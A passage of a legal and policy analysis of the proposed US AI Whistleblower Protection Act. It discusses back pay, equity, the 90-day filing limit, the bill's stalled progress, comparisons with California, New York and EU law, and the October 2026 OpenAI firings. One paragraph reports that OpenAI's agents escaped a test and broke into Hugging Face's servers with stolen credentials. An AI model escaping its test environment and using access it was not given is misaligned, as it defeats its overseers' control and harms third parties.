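The company's best argument might be that it responded appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the "failure to appropriately respond" wording because a worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and an employer could point to any response, however cosmetic. They probably overstate the burden, since Nyberg needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, and her afternoon's work supports that belief.

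The wording is a bigger problem for someone who reports earlier. If the company had fired Nyberg as soon as she told the head of safety, it could have argued that it had not yet failed to respond. Courts have protected Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblowers who reasonably believed that a violation was likely to follow. That might help her, but protection for an engineer's first warning to a manager should not depend on that argument.

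The company could also argue that Nyberg disclosed trade secrets. The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and it does not extend the 2016 immunity to reports of dangers that break no law. A court might be reluctant to accept this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Nyberg would be safer if the text ruled it out.

### What Nyberg could recover

Suppose Nyberg earned $280,000 a year in salary and another $280,000 a year in equity. That is close to the median for engineers at Anthropic, another leading AI company. Gitau and colleagues report that median as about $557,000, roughly half of it in equity, based on self-reported data. Nyberg wins her case 18 months after the firing, having earned $200,000 in another job in the meantime.

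Her lost salary comes to $420,000. OSHA takes interim earnings into account when it calculates back pay. Deducting her $200,000 in interim earnings before doubling gives $440,000, while deducting it after doubling gives $640,000. The False Claims Act also provides double back pay, and a judge in a case under that law doubled first, according to Zuckerman Law's *False Claims Act Whistleblower Disclosed Kickbacks*. The AI bill doubles the back pay "otherwise owed", which seems to favor deducting first.

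The treatment of equity matters even more. If it counts as back pay, her loss over the 18 months doubles to $840,000. The possible awards, before interest and other damages, are:

| What counts as back pay | Deduct earnings, then double | Double, then deduct earnings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Salary only | $440,000 | $640,000 |
| Salary and equity | $1,280,000 | $1,480,000 |

The bill does not mention equity. OSHA's rule for the anti-money-laundering law allows back pay to include bonuses and lost contributions to a profit-sharing plan, which helps Nyberg's case. But Gitau and colleagues cite a California decision that stock options are not "wages", and courts may consider the value of a private company's shares too speculative. Nyberg would probably recover the equity in some form if she could prove its value. However, a court could treat it as compensatory damages, which are not doubled, and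 her total would then be $860,000 if her earnings were deducted first.

### A leaver threatened with loss of equity

Suppose a company tells a departing researcher who has not reported anything to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it or lose $2 million in vested equity. The bill forbids retaliation "because of" a protected report, so the company can make the threat and probably carry it out if he refuses to sign. On these facts, the bill would not have helped Kokotajlo, whose case did much to prompt it.

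The bill would help the researcher if he signed and later told Congress about a danger. The anti-waiver clause would stop the company from using the agreement to take away his rights under the bill, and canceling his equity in response would be illegal retaliation against a former employee. He could seek the return of the equity or its value, but probably not double its value, since he had earned it before he left. It would also be illegal for the company to threaten his equity because he had warned his manager before leaving. He could not count on the bill's protection if he criticized the company in public.

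In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) object that the bill helps only people who have already spoken up. They want a ban, modeled on Rule 21F-17, on silencing agreements and a sentence that expressly defines taking back equity as retaliation. The ban would address these agreements before anyone had to risk breaking one. The omission of the ban may be deliberate, since Grassley said the bill was not about "upending any non-disclosure agreements" (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley).

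### The 90-day limit

Under the bill, a worker can sue only after filing a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The AIR21 procedure allows 90 days to file that complaint, and the bill sets no other deadline for it. The time limit for the lawsuit itself is longer. A worker has six years from the retaliation or three years from learning the relevant facts, apparently whichever is later, but never more than ten years.

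OSHA has interpreted nearly identical wording in the anti-money-laundering law to require a complaint within 90 days, even though the law allows years for a lawsuit. If Nyberg's company fired her on March 1, she would have until May 30 to file. If she filed in July, OSHA could dismiss the complaint as late, and the company could use the same argument to keep her out of court. The longer limits would then help only workers who filed on time and left their cases with the department for years.

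The mismatch probably comes from Dodd-Frank, which has the same long limits but lets workers go straight to court. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives the limit for filing a claim as at least three years. A court could agree, reasoning that Congress would not have allowed years for a lawsuit and then barred workers from reaching court if they missed a 90-day deadline, but a worker would be unwise to rely on that.

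OSHA makes some exceptions to the filing deadline, such as when a worker files on time with the wrong agency. The filing period also begins only when the worker learns of the employer's decision, so if a company canceled a former employee's equity years after he left, he would have a new 90 days to file. Grassley's 2020 antitrust law avoids much of the problem by giving workers 180 days to file with OSHA, as HIPAA Journal notes. A similar sentence in the AI bill would at least double the time and remove the doubt about which deadline applies.

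## The bill in Congress and its alternatives, June 2025 to December 2026

Congress could fix the filing deadline with one sentence, but the bill had made little progress by the summer of 2026. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) on the day Grassley introduced it. More than a year later, on June 5, 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed that referral as the latest action.

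The bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers. MeriTalk lists three Senate Republicans (Grassley, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley) and three Democrats (Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz). Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, lead the House companion, H.R. 3460. More than thirty senators belong to a caucus for whistleblower protection, according to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*. But Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, which does not have jurisdiction over the bill, so he cannot schedule a vote in HELP.

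### The amendment to the defense bill

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons tried to bypass the committee. They offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, S. 4784, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, so senators often try to attach measures that have stalled elsewhere.

The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists two amendments from Grassley and Coons, SA 6115 and SA 6444, without giving their subjects. The whistleblower text appears to be SA 6115. The Senate ordered both "to lie on the table", so a senator could call up either one later. Senators filed 541 amendments that day, and most filed this way never get a vote.

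The bill already covers contractors as well as employees, though Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment strengthens the bill by doing so. They also credit the amendment with meaningful remedies, which the bill has too. On these points, the amendment's only advantage is a better chance of reaching a vote.

Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December 2026, and it is unclear whether any version under negotiation includes the whistleblower language. If the final text leaves it out, S. 1792, H.R. 3460 and the amendment will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The sponsors would then have to introduce a new bill and start again in committee. An article in the National Law Review called it "critical" to pass an AI whistleblower law in this Congress, but the effort could continue in the next one, since Grassley's term runs until January 2029.

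### The Great American AI Act and other bills

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also released a broader proposal, a 269-page discussion draft, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Section 113 of the draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), deals with whistleblowers. The draft's definition of AI begins with almost the same wording as the one in Grassley's bill.

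Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of the three texts and the draft a step forward only "to an extent". They say all three protect workers who reasonably believe what they report, whether they report inside or outside the company, and all three bar agreements that require arbitration of future disputes. They do not explain where Section 113, still a draft when they wrote in August, falls short.

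Other AI bills are competing for attention. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members had introduced dozens of AI bills. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session on one of them, the FRONTIER Act, and for new language on containing AI systems.

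New safety rules would also make Grassley's bill more useful, because it counts a breach of any federal law connected with AI as an AI violation. Tech Policy Press reports that President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking developers to submit frontier models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Because the review is voluntary, an employee who revealed that a company had skipped it would not be reporting a violation, and would have to show a specific danger instead.

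### Who supports the bill

In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the chairman of the Senate HELP Committee, to support the bill. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office lists the signers, which include whistleblower organizations such as the Government Accountability Project and AI policy groups such as Encode AI, the Secure AI Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The groups argued that employees, more than regulators, had been among the first to warn about AI, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

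No AI company or trade association signed the letter. Neither Gitau and colleagues nor Sayidali and colleagues, who all want the bill to pass, mention a position for or against it from any AI company, trade association or employers' law firm. Companies may have lobbied in private or may have seen no need to oppose a bill that was not advancing. Most of the detailed criticism comes from people who want the bill to go further.

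### Objections and replies

Sayidali and colleagues name three gaps, including the lack of a ban on silencing agreements. To support a ban, they cite a March 2026 GAO report, which found that sweeping nondisclosure agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. A ban could be as narrow as Rule 21F-17, which lets companies keep nondisclosure agreements that don't impede reports to the SEC. That would answer a company that objected that it needs such agreements to protect its secrets.

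The bill also does not expressly bar a company from taking back a whistleblower's shares. A court might already treat that as retaliation. If so, adding an express ban would place no new obligation on employers and would spare the worker a long dispute.

The third gap concerns outside testers whom the company does not pay, such as academics and "red-teamers", who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and would let them sue without first going to the Labor Department. They point to *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), in which the Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley to employees of a public company's contractors.

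Sayidali and colleagues accept that a lab has to be able to cut off testers who break its rules. The AIR21 burdens of proof could allow for this, since the lab could show that it would have cut the tester off anyway. Choosing a remedy is harder. An unpaid academic has no job to return to and no back pay to double, so the useful remedy would be restored access. A judge could perhaps order that under the bill's clause on "any other appropriate remedy".

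Many AI researchers hold visas that depend on their employer, a problem that none of these changes would solve. An engineer on an H-1B visa generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, but the kick-out is not available until day 180. Gitau and colleagues propose work authorization for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending, for workers who make a credible showing that retaliation put their status at risk. How strictly officials applied the word "credible" would matter a great deal, because a worker who expected to lose a job for other reasons might file a complaint to gain time.

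Employers could also complain that the bill's standards are too vague to follow. There is a good reply for "substantial and specific danger", because federal employees have used the same phrase for decades. The Federal Circuit, which hears many of their appeals, considers how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Nyberg's demonstration on water utilities would probably meet that test, but a prediction that AI might someday escape human control probably would not.

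The reply does not work for the bill's newer wording. Gitau and colleagues say the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The clause on security vulnerabilities is also uncertain, because it covers only state-of-the-art models. A model could lose that status within months, even though a thief might still find it valuable.

Trade secrets are the employers' most substantial concern. OnLabor argues that the bill safeguards companies' legitimate interests. The limited list of recipients supports this view, since a worker who publishes secrets or gives them to a competitor gets no protection. The safeguard is weaker when the recipient is Congress. A federal law makes it a crime for agency staff to disclose trade secrets without authorization, but the Constitution protects members of Congress from liability for what they say in debate. Removing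 Congress from the list would reduce the risk of disclosure, but it would also exclude the recipient most likely to act on a danger that no agency regulates.

### Should the bill pay awards?

The argument for awards starts from the sound premise that a whistleblower can lose more than a court will restore. Double back pay covers the time between the firing and the judgment, but an engineer may then find that none of the few other leading labs will hire her. A judge could compensate her for that loss, but it is hard to prove.

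The next premise is that paying whistleblowers brings in information. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, attributes nearly $53 billion, about 70% of the civil fraud money the federal government recovered from 1987 to 2023, to whistleblower tips. Most such cases fall under the False Claims Act, which gives successful whistleblowers a share of the recovery. The money probably persuaded some of them to come forward, but the figure does not measure how many would have done so without it.

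Awards are hard to apply to AI because they are normally a share of a penalty. No law forbade the release of Nyberg's model, so her report would lead to no fine and no award. Where AI laws exist, the fines may be too small to fund a large award. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps them at $1 million per violation. The state pays no awards under that law, but if it paid them at the SEC's rates of 10% to 30%, one maximum fine would produce an award of $100,000 to $300,000, which Nyberg earned in about two to six months.

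Gitau and colleagues propose letting the Secretary of Labor fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million. They do not propose sharing the fine with whistleblowers, but a 10% to 30% share of that maximum would be $5 million to $15 million. Because the fine would punish retaliation and not the danger itself, sharing it would reward only whistleblowers whose employers had already retaliated against them.

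OSHA's process can help a worker even if nobody has broken an AI safety law. It costs nothing to use and can end in an order to rehire, but OSHA finds merit in so few complaints that few workers should expect such an order. An award program would not help the other workers unless their reports led to large penalties. AI workers therefore lose little for now because the bill leaves out awards, though they would lose more if Congress passed AI safety rules with large fines.

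### California, New York and the European Union

While the bill has been pending, some workers have gained protection under other laws. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law section 740, had already taken its present broad form in January 2022. The European Union's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2, 2026.

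| Law | What the worker can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bill (not enacted) | Breaches of federal law connected with AI, poor responses to specific dangers, security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| California's SB 53 | Breaches of SB 53, specific dangers from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Court orders, attorney's fees |
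| New York's section 740 | Breaches of any law, specific dangers to public health or safety | Public bodies, managers | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU rules | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, authorities and, under some conditions, the public | Compensation under each country's law |

Nyberg, who had almost nothing to rely on in May 2025, might now be able to use SB 53. It protects employees of frontier AI developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and a security engineer could qualify. The danger they report must also be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An attack on water utilities could plausibly cause that much harm. A chatbot that gave a few patients dangerous medical advice would fall well short of the threshold, but the federal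 bill could still protect an employee who reported it.

New York's statute would fit Nyberg's case better if she worked there. It does not require the danger to be catastrophic, and it counts Congress as a public body. It usually requires workers to make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before reporting outside the company. Nyberg did this when she told the head of safety. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and workers could then report breaches of it under section 740.

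The EU directive goes further than American law in two respects. Once a worker shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that its action was not retaliation. A worker can also go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to allow public disclosure in similar cases. But the directive would give little protection to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

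Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill's protection for reporting breaches of law covers only federal law, so a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 could not rely on it. California's statutes already protect many such reports, but they do not offer double back pay.

State protection also depends on Congress leaving state AI laws in place. In a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups argued that a federal law overriding state ones (preemption) would eliminate AI safety standards. Workers would then have fewer violations to report, and the bill's protection for reports of danger would matter more.

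### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

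The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

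If the bill had been law, Korbak would have had trouble showing that METR was a protected recipient. The U.S. Senate text lists only public officials and public bodies as outside recipients. It also protects workers who assist an investigation, but only if the government conducts it.

His best argument, which a judge would probably reject, would come from the clause on internal reports. It protects a report to "another individual working for the employer" who the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate misconduct. The clause does not require that individual to be an employee, and OpenAI had asked METR to investigate. But METR's staff do not work for OpenAI, and its findings are valuable largely because of that independence.

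Korbak would also have to show he told METR about an AI violation or a security vulnerability. The agents used stolen credentials in the break-in, so he might reasonably have believed a federal law had been broken. A disagreement about how much background to share with METR would be less likely to qualify. The public accounts do not include what he told METR. If his report were protected, OpenAI could not easily defend the firing by calling it a breach of policy. OpenAI would have a much better defense if he had also shared sensitive material unrelated to any danger.

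Balesni's work with other companies would not be protected, since competitors are not on the list either. He said on X that he believed OpenAI fired the three for prioritizing safety over the company's near-term interests. The bill would protect particular reports but not a worker's priorities in general. Any of the three would have a stronger claim if they had raised a specific danger with a manager before the firings. Their letter described the firings, so it could not have caused them.

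SB 53 also leaves outside evaluators off its list of recipients. The amendment Gitau and colleagues propose would protect METR's staff if they reported OpenAI to the government, but not OpenAI's staff if they reported to METR. Congress could fix this by including among the permitted recipients any evaluator the employer has asked to examine its systems. This would expose few secrets to strangers, because the company would already have chosen to give the evaluator access.

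The bill is a better fit for another firing at OpenAI. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. If she raised a specific danger with her superiors, the bill would protect that report. The case would then depend on why OpenAI fired her, and the company would have to prove that it would have fired her even if she had not made the report.
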